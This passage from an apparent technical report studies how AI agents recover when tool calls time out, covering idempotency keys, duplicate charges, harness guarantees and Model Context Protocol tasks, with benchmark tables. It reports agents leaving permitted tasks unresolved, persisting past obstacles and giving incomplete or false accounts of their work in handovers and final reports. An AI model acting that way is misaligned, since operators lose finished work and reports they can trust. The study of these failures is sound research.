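Some of this caution is avoidable. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, tested a more selective rule, which also permits a retry if a late copy of the original would change nothing. This is the stricter test of idempotence described earlier, applied to a copy that arrives after the agent's next action. "Create this record if it doesn't exist" passes if the agent next creates a different record, but not if it next deletes the same one. A plain charge also fails, because a late copy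 would take the money again. Across 27 checks in which the original reply never arrived, the selective rule completed six workflows without breaking any result it had already confirmed. A rule that always waited for the original reply completed none. Blind retry completed nine, but three of them violated the goal.

### One line in the prompt

Models do not always apply the rule about evidence, even when they have everything they need. Liu and colleagues gave three models a timeout, a "not found" result and a full description of the tool contract. The service would merge requests with the same key, and keys lasted 24 hours. The prompt included the original request's key, and the right answer was to retry with it. Some versions of the prompt added a line with a second key that offered no protection, and these versions differed only in how they described that key.

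GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the valid key in all 40 decisions in every version. GPT-5.6 Luna did not:

| Description of the extra key | Reused the valid key | Retried without protection | Left the task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

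Every unprotected retry used the decoy. The name "recovery key" may have suggested that Luna should use it, but that doesn't explain why Luna so often gave up when the prompt called the key unrelated. Three more phrasings of each kind gave a similar pattern, with 27 of 120 decisions correct for "recovery key" phrases and 113 of 120 for neutral ones.

The bottom two rows of the table also show why counting duplicates is not enough. Neither description led to duplicates, but Luna finished the task far more often with one than with the other. The experiment covered only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off.

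An agent that declines to retry at one step can still retry at a later one. In a separate test without keys, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated writes in 65% of episodes with late commits. The tasks and settings differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

### Using the rule as a filter and costs as a ranking

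An agent can combine the two approaches by first ruling out every unsafe action and then choosing the best of the rest. Zhu and colleagues built such a planner in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. It works in a loop:

1. The planner lists every hidden state compatible with what the agent has seen.
2. For each possible action (query, write, wait, compensate or hand over), it works out what would happen in every one of those states.
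3. It rejects any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in even one state, however unlikely.
4. It ranks the remaining actions by the chance of finishing the task with proof, then by how much of the task they are likely to complete, then by cost.
5. The agent takes one action, and the planner drops the states that don't fit the result and starts again.

Finishing with proof is stricter than finishing. Every remaining state must satisfy the goal, and no request still in flight may upset it later.

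Zhu and colleagues tested the planner's advice with two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 cases each. Both versions of the agent saw the same evidence, but only one also saw the planner's recommended action. The agents finished with proof in 30 of 58 runs with the advice and 9 of 58 without it. The advised agent succeeded in every pair where the unadvised agent did, and in 21 others.

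The advice reduced the number of unsafe proposals that the safety filter had to block, from 317 to 123. It does not explain the absence of new violations, because the filter blocked unsafe proposals in both versions.

The comparison also doesn't show how much planning several steps ahead contributed, because no version of the agent received advice from a simpler method. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods, two of them fixed sets of rules, each completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner's simulated fees were slightly lower (188 units, compared with 192 for one of the rule sets), but it took 9.5 seconds of computation in total instead of 0.14. Advice from a short list of rules might therefore have helped the models just as much.

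Unlike real agents, the planner also had a complete list of the possible delays and of how each future attempt might turn out. A real billing service might behave in a way that isn't on the list, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

### When agents hand over, and what they leave behind

In LIMBO, agents usually asked the operator when they had no way to look up a write, but much less often when they could look it up. Li found that GPT-6 Sol asked for help in 12% of late-commit episodes, but in only 3% when the harness announced that it would verify before any identical retry. The harness's check could not detect requests in flight either, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

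Agents may also go on too long because they have no explicit way to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Almost all the agents found enough evidence of the obstacle, usually within about eight steps, but 34% carried on until they had used all 80 steps. Adding a tool for escalating to a person reduced this to 6.7%, but also led to ten premature handovers in which the fault would have cleared after two failed calls.

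Nearly all the handover messages described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% did not fully describe what the agent had already done. This omission is dangerous when the outcome is unknown, because the person may repeat the action. Zhu and colleagues recommend listing the exact requests, the known effects, the possibilities that remain open, the unfinished work, the permitted next steps and the resources already used. For the charge, a useful message would be: "I sent one $1,200 charge for invoice 1042 at 14:00 and got no reply. Searches at 14:01 and 14:04 found nothing, but the charge could still go through. I have not emailed the customer. Please ask the billing company whether the request is still pending, and do not charge again until it confirms."

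### A procedure for the charge and the email

These results suggest the following order of steps after an error:

1. Establish whether the outcome is really unknown. If the service clearly refused the request, the agent can correct it and try again.
2. If the original carried a key that is still valid, and the customer still owes the money, resend the saved request with that key.
3. Otherwise, look for the action by a unique identifier. If it is there, carry on with the task.
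4. If it isn't, wait for the documented lag and for any documented limit on late requests, then look again. If the provider guarantees both, a second empty result justifies a retry.
5. Without such a guarantee, ask a person if that costs less than the likely mistake.
6. If nobody answers in time, follow a policy that the operator has set in advance, and report the outcome as unknown.

While the outcome is unknown, the agent can continue with any work that doesn't depend on it, but it should not send the same charge through another payment company. The system in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) stops switching suppliers in this situation and records which supplier it has to resolve the outcome with. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) supports an explicit policy for the last step, since stopping and proceeding under uncertainty are both defensible.

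For the $1,200 charge, an agent with a valid key can decide at step 2. Without a key, the agent looks up the invoice, waits for the lag to pass and looks again. If the charge is still missing and the provider sets no limit on late requests, the agent asks a person. If nobody is available, charging again is the better choice under the invented costs when the chance of a duplicate is 20%, but not when the service is overloaded and the chance is 71%. The agent often can't tell which applies, so leaving the invoice unpaid overnight is the safer default. By morning most late requests will have gone through or failed, and the business can still collect the money.

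The agent holds the email notice until the charge has gone through. Email tools often don't accept a key, so if the call to send the notice also times out, the agent searches the sent folder, waits for the lag to pass and searches again. If the notice is still missing, the rule about evidence forbids sending it again, but sending it again has the lower expected cost. Suppose a duplicate notice costs $1 in annoyance and a missing one costs $10 because the customer disputes an unexplained charge. Sending again is then cheaper than giving up as long as the chance of a duplicate is below 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. If the chance is 20%, sending again costs 20 cents on average, so paying $5 for a person's time would be wasteful.

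The agent should include the invoice number in both copies and mention that there was only one charge, or the customer may think the second notice is for a second payment. If the email were instead a $1,200 order to a supplier, a duplicate could cost as much as a double charge, so the agent should handle it as cautiously as the charge.

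## Whether the model, the harness or the tool should prevent duplicates

The agent has to do a lot to follow the invoice procedure, and most of the steps would be unnecessary if the billing service accepted a key. The model's developer, the harness's builder and the tool's provider could each take responsibility for preventing duplicates, and there is a good case for each.

### Three answers

Models have quickly become better at avoiding duplicates. In LIMBO, when a query could reveal whether a write had taken effect, GPT-4.1 usually duplicated the write, while the best newer models almost never did. Unlike fixed code, a model can also read a provider's documentation, notice that the customer has cancelled, or decide to ask a person. A better model improves the agent's handling of every tool at once, even if providers never change their tools.

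One of Wang's results supports this view. Giving agents a way to verify outcomes reduced incorrect final claims by 48 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid these errors. Its caution partly made up for the weaker interface.

The argument for preventing duplicates in the harness is that a company running an agent can change its harness quickly, but usually controls neither the model nor the billing service. Code in the harness also does the same thing every time and keeps working when the company switches models. The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues built required no change to the model. AWS recommends a similar layer for agents. It derives a key from the operation's inputs, checks its own store for an earlier result before running anything, and forwards the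 key to any outside service that accepts one.

The service, however, is the only party that receives every copy of a request, including copies that the harness has given up on. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that nothing built on top of a tool can replace its cooperation. Suppose the charge times out, and the billing service offers no key, no status query and no other way to establish the outcome. Each way of settling the matter then carries a risk:

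- Charging again may take the money twice.
- Treating the charge as done may leave the invoice unpaid.
- Issuing a refund may return money that the service never took.
- Abandoning the task without a refund may leave an unwanted charge in place.

Waiting avoids all four risks but leaves the task unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov derive this from their definitions and leave a formal proof for later. Their conclusion agrees with Li's proof that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates.

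### The end-to-end argument

Engineers had a similar debate about computer networks in the early 1980s. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. A partial version inside the network may still improve performance.

Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet, but a faulty disk or a bug in the copying program can still damage the file. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from disk, recalculate its checksum and send the result to the first computer, which compares it with the original's. With this check in place, perfect delivery by the network only reduces how often the transfer has to restart.

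"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" explains why a network can't prevent all duplicates. The network can discard extra copies that it creates itself, but when an application repeats a request, the network treats the repeat as a new message. One of the paper's examples is a person who gets no response from a remote computer and logs in a second time. An agent does much the same thing when it writes a new tool call after a timeout.

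By the same argument, some acknowledgements are of little use. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, notified the sender when a message reached its destination, but applications depended on whether the other computer had acted on it. Saltzer and colleagues wanted the receiving application itself to reply "I did it" or "I didn't". For the $1,200 charge, a receipt from a message queue proves only that the queue has the request.

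This supports having the service prevent duplicates, but the service can't do it alone. If two requests for $1,200 arrive, the billing service can't distinguish a retry from a charge for another invoice. The agent's side has to label the requests, and the service has to act on the labels. SWALLOW, a storage system that Saltzer and colleagues describe, divides the work this way. Each write names an object and a version, which is enough for the storage server to recognise a repeat.

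On this reading, a harness that only checks before retrying is like the network that checks every packet. It makes duplicates rarer but can't rule them out. A harness that creates and saves a key does part of the job of the sender's end.

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, partly because the ends can be hard to identify. If the billing service passes the charge to a bank, the bank is the real end, and the key has to reach it. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, adds trust as a criterion for where to put a function. A company that relies on its billing provider to prevent duplicates is trusting the provider to store keys correctly, and the provider's guarantee does not help if it loses them.

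### What predicts a duplicate in LIMBO

Li compared the factors by measuring how well each predicts whether an episode contains a duplicate. The analysis covers eight models in the minimal harness. It separates faults that an immediate query can settle, such as a lost acknowledgement, from late commits and redelivery, which an immediate query can't settle.

| Factor | Share when a query can settle the matter | Share when it cannot |
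|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

These are shares of the explained variance, which is the part of the variation in outcomes that the three factors can predict together. Someone who knew nothing about an episode could only guess from the overall duplicate rate, which was 11% for the faults in the left-hand column and 66% for those in the right. Knowing the model, the contract and the fault allows better predictions. Li measured the improvement with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

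R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the factors ÷ log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the predictions assigned to what happened. R² is 0 if the factors don't help predict what happens and 1 if they predict every episode perfectly. It was 0.51 when a query could show whether the action had taken effect and 0.72 when it couldn't.

A factor's contribution can depend on which others are already known, so Li used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. In an invented example with two factors, suppose the model alone gives an R² of 0.20, the contract alone gives 0.10, and both together give 0.36. The model contributes 0.20 if it is added first and 0.26 if it is added second, an average of 0.23. The contract contributes 0.10 or 0.16, an average of 0.13. The model's share is therefore 0.23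 ÷ 0.36, or 64%.

The 53% means that when a query can show whether the action took effect, the most useful thing to know is which model is running. Without such a query, knowing the model hardly helps, and it is most useful to know what the tool guarantees. The figure is not the share of duplicates that models cause, or the share that a perfect model would prevent.

The shares also depend on what Li chose to compare. In another experiment, which used only frontier models, the model's share fell from 53% to 39% for faults that a query can settle, because those models behaved alike. The contract's share would likewise shrink if every tool accepted keys, even though keys would matter just as much.

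Li had planned to analyse all these faults together, and that analysis attributed only 9% to the model. Li added the split later, so it is exploratory. The experiment that put keys on every write is stronger evidence about contracts because it changed nothing else. In that experiment, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

### Four harnesses with the same model

Li also ran LIMBO's tasks in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and Codex CLI) and compared them with the minimal harness. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that ran in all four.

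| Harness | Duplicates when the write had already taken effect | Duplicates after a late commit | Duplicates under redelivery | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0% | 67% | 75% | 71% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 2% | 71% | 75% | 70% |
| Hermes Agent | 0% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Codex CLI | 2% | 67% | 75% | 71% |

The differences are well within the margins of error. The choice of harness accounted for 3% of the explained variance when a query could show whether the action had taken effect, and 0% when it couldn't. It had a large effect on token use, with an episode using about 153,000 tokens in Codex CLI, compared with 12,000 in the minimal harness.

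These four products behaved alike, but other harnesses might not, so the choice of harness can still matter. Li limited all four to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same opening instructions, which removed some of their differences. None of them seems to have resent timed-out writes automatically either, because lost acknowledgements would then have caused many more duplicates, as they did when Li added automatic retries to the minimal harness.

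### What a protective layer can do

Li's guard is a harness layer built to prevent duplicates. It checks before every identical retry, as the wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues does, and uses the tool contract to do four more things:

- It attaches an idempotency key wherever the tool accepts one.
- It checks again once the documented visibility lag has passed.
- If a write is not idempotent and no query can verify it, the guard blocks the repeat and asks the model to escalate to a person.
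- It adds a note for the model when an outcome is unknown.

The guard is less than 200 lines of code. The table compares its exactly-once success with that of two alternatives. One is five sentences of advice in the prompt, including a reminder that a timeout does not mean the action failed. The other is an ideal layer that can read LIMBO's hidden records, so it can detect requests in flight and block any repeat of a write that will still take effect.

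| Model | No help | Advice in the prompt | Guard | Ideal layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 78% | 76% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 77% | 77% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 77% | 76% | 88% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 59% | 67% | 76% | 83% |

The guard helped the weakest model most, raising MAI-Code 1.1 Flash from 59% to 76%, about level with the much stronger models. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash still completed 99% of its tasks. Advice in the prompt achieved about half that gain. Claude Opus 5.5 gained nothing, because it already checked before retrying.

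GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse with the guard, which included a note that it would verify before any identical retry. With this note, the model asked for help less often after late commits, and it checked and then retried in 88% of those episodes, up from 59% without the guard. The guard's query couldn't detect requests still in flight, so duplicates became more common.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar mistake at MIT. A network there checked every packet on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed it delivered data reliably. But the data was unprotected while stored inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare the files with old printouts and correct them by hand.

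Li suggests that a guard should attach keys silently, or state that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it. This is sensible but untested on GPT-6 Sol, because Li removed the note only for the two models the guard helped most. Their duplicate rate stayed at 36%.

The ideal layer, which represents the most that software on the agent's side could achieve with LIMBO's original contracts, averaged 87%. It still produced duplicates in 105 episodes. In 95% of those, the network had delivered a single request twice to a tool that took no key, so there was no retry to block. With keys on every write, even the ordinary guard reached 99%.

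Companies that sell software for this layer acknowledge the same limit. For example, Temporal, which makes a workflow engine, explains in its *Activity Definition* that the workflow registers only one completion for each retried step, although the step itself may run several times. Temporal therefore recommends idempotency keys and notes that the service receiving the call has to enforce them.

### Services that will not change

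A company can't make its billing provider accept idempotency keys, and it may have an invoice due now. The evidence suggests that agents will have to work with poor tool contracts for some time. Few of LIMBO's non-idempotent writes accept a key, and Li thinks the proportion may be even lower in real services.

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's provider attach four yes-or-no labels, one of which marks the tool as idempotent. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools on public servers. Of these tools, 26% had no labels, or 47% after excluding one publisher that supplied nearly half of them. In a smaller random sample, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 59% of 2,766 tools.

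Even if a tool has all four labels, an agent can't learn from them how to send an idempotency key, look up a status or reverse an action. On its blog, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that the labels are only hints, which software should not trust unless it trusts the server, and that firm guarantees belong elsewhere. The idempotent label also covers only repeats with the same arguments, so it doesn't rule out a duplicate when the model rewords them in a retry.

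The protocol's newer tasks feature gives the caller a handle for checking on a long-running request. This helps once the handle arrives, but the reply carrying it can get lost. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the caller then doesn't know whether the earlier request, the one that starts the task, took effect.

The objection is therefore right about who will have to cope with weak contracts, but neither the harness nor the model can guarantee what the service doesn't. It also overstates how much has to change. The labels show only what a tool declares, and some tools may accept keys or remove duplicates without declaring it. If a tool is a thin layer over a payment company's interface that already takes keys, its author only has to pass the key through. A company that owns the database the agent writes to can make the change itself. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* recommends conditional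 writes for this, such as inserting a row only if its identifier is new.

For an outside service with no key, AWS suggests running the step at most once per attempt and switching off retries. This prevents the program from repeating the charge, but it can leave the invoice unpaid if the program crashes after recording that the step has started but before sending the charge. AWS's claim that the step runs exactly once is therefore too strong.

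Someone then has to find the unpaid invoices. Saltzer and colleagues note that banks audit their accounts anyway, and that these audits also catch errors made by the underlying software. A cheap method that makes such errors rare may then be better than an expensive one that eliminates them. A company whose billing provider doesn't accept keys could likewise switch off automatic retries and compare its invoices with the provider's list of charges every morning. This would reveal both missing and double charges, though a customer may notice a second $1,200 charge before the company does.

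## What a harness must guarantee for an agent's beliefs to be true

A morning comparison of invoices and charges finds errors only after the agent has acted on them. Until then, the agent relies on its world model, which is what it believes about outside systems, such as "the customer has paid" or "the notice has not gone out yet". The world model is text in the agent's context and any notes it saves, and nearly everything the agent reads about outside systems comes through the harness. If the harness passes on something false, the agent often has no other source to check it against.

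A record of what the harness sent and received is safer to keep than a conclusion about the outcome. "The harness sent a $1,200 charge at 14:00 and had no reply by 14:00:30" is true whatever happened at the billing service, and it will stay true. "The charge failed" may be false from the start, and "the customer has not paid" can become false a minute later.

### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose the billing service has charged the card but the reply gets lost, and the harness reports "charge failed: timeout". The mistake can then run through the rest of the task:

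| Where the text appears | What it contains | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | "Charge failed: timeout" | The customer has paid $1,200 |
| Plan | "Try the customer's other card" | Another charge would be a duplicate |
| Summary of the earlier steps | "First card failed, second card charged" | The customer has paid $2,400 |
| Notes for the next agent | "Ask the customer to replace the first card" | Both cards work |
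| Final report | "Invoice paid, $1,200 collected" | The customer is owed $1,200 |

Each entry follows reasonably from the one before it. Harnesses write summaries when a context grows too long, and this one is especially harmful because it omits the word "timeout", the only clue that the first charge might have gone through.

In their experiment giving agents a false error after a successful write, Pakhomov and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agents finished. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They paired each of two messages with each of two database states, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there in 1,040 runs.

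| State of the database | Tasks completed after a success message | Tasks completed after a failure message |
|---|---|---|
| The write is there | 49% | 38% |
| The write is missing | 28% | 45% |

Agents performed best when the message matched the database. A false report of failure lowered performance by about 10 percentage points, and a false report of success by 17. Part of the difference between these two drops may come from wording, since only the failure message explicitly stated whether any data had changed.

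In a second experiment, an agent saved a wrong value, and researchers edited its history before another model took over. When they rewrote the history to show the agent saving the right value, but left the wrong value saved, the new model's accuracy on the remaining items fell from 50% to 44%. When they kept the mistake in the history and added a note with the right value, accuracy was 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. Much of the helpful note's benefit came from giving away an answer, and nobody has run the same test on a real summarising program. Still, a harness that shortens a history would do better to keep an error with its correction than to remove the error.

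### Seven guarantees

A harness can prevent most of these errors if it guarantees the following:

| Guarantee | False belief it prevents |
|---|---|
| It marks each result as succeeded, failed without effect, or unknown | "The charge failed", when no reply came |
| It logs each intended action before sending it | "I have not charged anyone yet", after a crash |
| It gives each action one identity that survives retries, restarts and shortened context | "This is a new charge", when it is a repeat |
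| It allows no hidden retries of unprotected writes | "I sent one request", when other software sent three |
| It keeps a handle on work that continues in the background | "The charge has stopped", after a cancellation |
| It labels what it reads with how fresh the data is | "There is no charge", when the search is out of date |
| It checks the final report against the log | "The task is complete", when an outcome is unresolved |

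### Three labels for a result

A harness should report a call as "failed without effect" only when it has proof that nothing ran. It has that proof if the connection never opened, or if the tool contract guarantees that the particular error means nothing ran. After any other error, the outcome is unknown. Zhang's runtime, Agent libOS, follows this rule and never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a terminated process as evidence that a call did not run.

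Reports of success need checking too. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes a harness called Praxa that distinguishes dispatched actions from verified ones. To count an action as verified, Praxa needs evidence from a query that does more than repeat the provider's initial acknowledgement. If the billing service answers "accepted", a harness that works this way would look up the invoice before telling the agent that the customer has paid.

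These labels take work, because someone has to classify every tool's errors, and verifying each write takes an extra query. They also depend on accurate replies from the tools. If a tool reports success for a half-finished job and nobody verifies it, the harness will label the job as succeeded.

An accurate label keeps a false statement out of the agent's context, but it doesn't ensure a good decision, because the agent still needs a safe next step.

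### Logging the intent, and where a crash can strike

A harness that saves each request and its idempotency key before sending them also has a log, which survives a crash, of what it was about to send. It logs each reply when it arrives.

Suppose the harness crashes at some point in this sequence and restarts. The last column of the table shows what a durable workflow engine usually does.

| When the harness crashes | What the log contains | What happened to the card | What the engine does on restart |
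|---|---|---|---|
| Before logging the intent | Nothing | No charge | Runs the step |
| After logging the intent, before sending | The intent | No charge | Runs the step again, or stops for a person |
| After sending, before any reply | The intent | Charged, not charged, or about to be | Runs the step again, or stops for a person |
| After a confirmation, before logging it | The intent | Charged | Runs the step again, or stops for a person |
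| After logging the confirmation | The intent and the result | Charged | Reuses the saved result |

The log is the same in the three middle rows, so the restarted harness, like an agent after a timeout, can't determine from it whether the action took effect. In the fourth row, the harness had already received the answer but lost it.

To reduce uncertainty about whether a request was sent before a crash, the harness can write another log entry immediately before sending it. If that entry is missing after a crash, the harness never sent the request and can safely start again. If the entry is there, the request may or may not have been sent, because the crash could have happened between writing the entry and sending the request.

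Zhang's runtime makes a similar distinction. It writes the intent and reserves the necessary permissions in one database transaction, then checks the permissions again just before sending. After a restart, it abandons a logged intent only if it can establish that sending never began. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and the runtime can query the provider for it only if a developer has installed a lookup for that tool. It can also mark the whole task as needing attention.

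Workflow engines handle the middle rows differently. Temporal may run the step again, which is why it recommends idempotency keys. *How do you retry an agent step without repeating its side effect?*, a guide from the vendor Akka, describes its engine's more cautious approach. The engine skips any call it has recorded as executed. If the outcome is unknown, it marks the call as unresolved and escalates to a person.

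Akka also claims that this record prevents a second call even if the provider accepts no key. That is true once the engine has recorded an outcome. In the middle rows, the engine avoids a duplicate only by stopping, and the invoice may remain unpaid until someone decides what to do. Akka recommends writing the record in the same transaction as the change the call made, but this works only for data the engine holds, not for a charge on a customer's card.

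Logging intents requires one durable write before each side effect, plus the work of resolving any intents a crash leaves open. People do most of this work, since a computer can write a log entry far faster than an employee can investigate a charge.

### An action ledger in practice

Cloudflare's *Actions* documents a product with a log of this kind. A developer defines a tool and can give it a key, such as the invoice number. The ledger adds a row marked "pending" before the tool runs and changes it to "settled" when the tool succeeds. What happens on the next call with the same key depends on how the first one ended:

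| How the first call ended | What remains in the ledger | What the next call does |
|---|---|---|
| The tool succeeded | A settled row with the result | Returns the saved result |
| The tool raised an error or timed out | Nothing, because the ledger deletes the row | Runs the tool again |
| The process died, and the developer had set a key | A pending row | Returns an error for five minutes, then runs the tool again |
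| The process died, and the developer had set no key | A pending row | Returns an error |

After a crash, the error reports that an earlier attempt is still pending, so that the model does not blindly retry. The ledger offers no such protection when a lost reply causes a timeout, although the outcome is also unknown in that case. If the billing service charges the card but the confirmation is lost, the action times out after the default thirty seconds and the ledger deletes the action's row. The model then sees an error, calls the tool again and charges the customer a second time.

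Cloudflare treats a key set by the developer as a promise that the action is safe to run again. Cloudflare's example action charges an invoice, but its code passes only the invoice number to the charging function, so running it again is safe only if that function, or the provider behind it, detects repeated charges. A developer should therefore pass the key on to the provider.

If the provider doesn't accept keys, the developer could give the billing request a time limit shorter than thirty seconds and return "outcome unknown" as an ordinary result if the request times out. The ledger would save that result and return it for every later call about the same invoice. This would prevent a second charge, but someone would have to resolve the unknown outcome outside the ledger before the agent could charge that invoice again.

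### One identity, with no hidden copies

If the harness shortens the context, it may delete the original call along with its idempotency key, and the model will then write a call that looks like a new charge. The harness should keep unresolved actions and their keys outside the context and add them back after every summary or restart. This requires storage and a rule for matching new calls to old ones, and it is fully effective only if the provider honours the key.

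Identifiers that software creates automatically are often too short-lived to detect a repeated action. If a developer sets no key, Cloudflare's ledger uses the ID of the model's tool call, so it detects a repeat of that call but not a new call for the same charge.

The Model Context Protocol has the same problem. In July 2026 the project removed a feature that let a client reconnect after a reply was interrupted and receive what it had missed (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A broken connection now loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new ID. If the request was a $1,200 charge, the server receives two unrelated IDs and may make the charge twice. The tool's arguments therefore have to include an ID for the action that stays the same across retries, because the protocol's request ID changes.

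A harness should switch off automatic retries for any write that is neither idempotent nor covered by a key, and treat a broken connection during such a write as an unknown outcome. It should not take this rule as permission to resend every call, because a client library that did so automatically would add another hidden layer of retries, like the one that caused so many duplicates in LIMBO.

Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol give a harness some help in telling which writes are safe to repeat. By default, the protocol treats an unlabelled tool as one that can change things, may be destructive and is not idempotent. A harness that follows these defaults won't automatically repeat a call to an unlabelled billing tool. It also won't repeat a harmless unlabelled search, so more temporary faults will reach the model. The harness still can't prevent duplicates that the network creates after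 a request is sent.

### Handles for work in the background

A timeout is much less troubling if the harness can ask about the request later. The Model Context Protocol offers this through tasks, which entered its core as an experimental feature in November 2025. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, experience in production led to so much redesign that tasks now belong in an optional extension. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a draft of the extension, sets out the procedure:

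1. The client states in its request that it supports tasks.
2. The server decides whether to answer normally or to create a task. If it creates one, it must store the task before replying with its ID.
3. The client saves the ID, so that it can continue after a crash.
4. The client asks for the task's status at intervals until the task ends. The server includes the result or the error in its answer.

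For the $1,200 charge, the billing tool could return an ID within a second and then finish the charge, however long that takes. The harness would correctly report to the agent that the charge was in progress instead of reporting a timeout.

The five task statuses don't correspond neatly to the three labels, though. A harness that translates them by name will create false beliefs.

| Task status | What the harness can conclude |
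|---|---|
| Working | The outcome is unknown, and the work may still be going on |
| Input required | The server needs something from the client before it can finish |
| Completed | The request ran to its end, but the result may itself be a tool error |
| Failed | An error ended the request, or the server gave up after the task's lifetime expired. The charge may have gone through |
| Cancelled | The work ended early, possibly after some of its effects |

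The harness has to read the result of a completed task. It should treat a failed or cancelled task as one that may have taken effect, unless the tool contract rules that out.

Cancellation needs the most care. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it doesn't have to stop the work, and the task can still end as completed. The draft also allows the client to delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. Deleting the record is reasonable for a slow report that nobody wants any more, but if the task is a charge, the agent would believe it had stopped the payment and the client wouldn't find out if the payment went through. A harness should keep checking any task with side effects until the task reaches a final status, and only then tell the agent what happened.

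When a late result arrives, the harness has to deliver it even if the agent has moved on. A timestamped message works best: "The charge sent at 14:00 went through at 14:01:30. An earlier message listed its outcome as unknown." If the agent has meanwhile told the customer that the payment is outstanding, it can send a correction.

Handles require the server to store each task and the harness to keep checking its status. The client can't require the server to create a task, and the Model Context Protocol project notes that support varies between client programs. If the reply with the task's ID is lost, the client can't recover the ID by listing tasks, because the July revision removed that method. A provider could solve this by letting the client look up the charge under an identifier the client chose.

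### Reads with a date on them

The result "no charge found" is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't include the time up to which the records are complete. A harness can make the result accurate by adding that time, as in "no charge found in records complete to 14:02". If the service doesn't supply the time, the harness can work it out from the documented visibility lag or state that the lag is unknown.

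The July revision of the Model Context Protocol introduced a freshness field. According to the project, a server must attach a number of milliseconds to its lists of tools and to the resources that clients read, as a hint about how long a client can reuse its copy. This number doesn't show how old the data was when the server sent it. The requirement also doesn't cover the results of tool calls, which an agent would normally use to search for a charge.

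The Model Context Protocol project lists as open questions whether to add labels to tool responses and whether labels should be able to change from one call to the next. Li proposes firmer additions: a standard argument for idempotency keys, a status query for every write, and published limits on how long a write can take to become visible and how late a request can take effect.

A timestamp also helps when information may be out of date. Suppose an agent reads at 9:00 that an invoice is unpaid and charges the card at noon. An accountant may have recorded a bank transfer in between. If the context shows when the harness read the status, the agent or the harness can decide to read it again before charging. This takes one more query, and a guarded write can catch a change between the query and the charge. A timestamp can't reveal a request that has yet to take effect.

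### How much the guarantees help

AFT-Bench, the test behind Wang's results on interfaces, measures several of these guarantees separately. Wang first ran a scripted agent to confirm that each fault occurred and that each feature worked as designed. Three language models then worked through six kinds of workload, with the tasks, faults and grading held fixed, producing 2,385 results. Each comparison matched runs that differed only in the interface, and the surrounding software did not make up for what the weaker interface lacked. When Wang removed verification, for example, the agent had no hidden way to check an outcome.

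| Feature | Fault | Matched pairs | Improvement with the feature | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming a call under its original identity | A brief interruption | 72 | 100 points more recovery | 100 to 100 |
| Lasting record of the call's progress | The program loses its memory | 72 | 100 points more recovery | 100 to 100 |
| Idempotency and related guarantees | The reply gets lost after the action | 72 | 56.9 points fewer duplicates | 37.5 to 76.4 |
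| Guarded writes and permission checks | Data or permissions have changed | 72 | 50.0 points fewer unsafe writes | 30.6 to 68.1 |
| Checking the outcome | The tool reports the wrong result | 144 | 27.8 points fewer false final claims | 18.1 to 37.5 |

In two further comparisons, loading tool descriptions only when needed saved about 4,000 tokens, and the models found the right tool at least as often.

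The two 100-point results mean that the agent recovered in every pair with the feature and in none without it. This mostly shows that the features work as intended, because each fault destroyed exactly what the matching feature preserves. The results are still informative because they were the same for all three models. Even the most capable model could not make up for a missing record of its own progress.

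The duplicate result varied more, and the benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models. Wang also repeated the tests of unsafe and duplicate writes on a database that keeps its data after a restart. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe writes, and the stronger ones produced none. Most of the other tests used simulated services.

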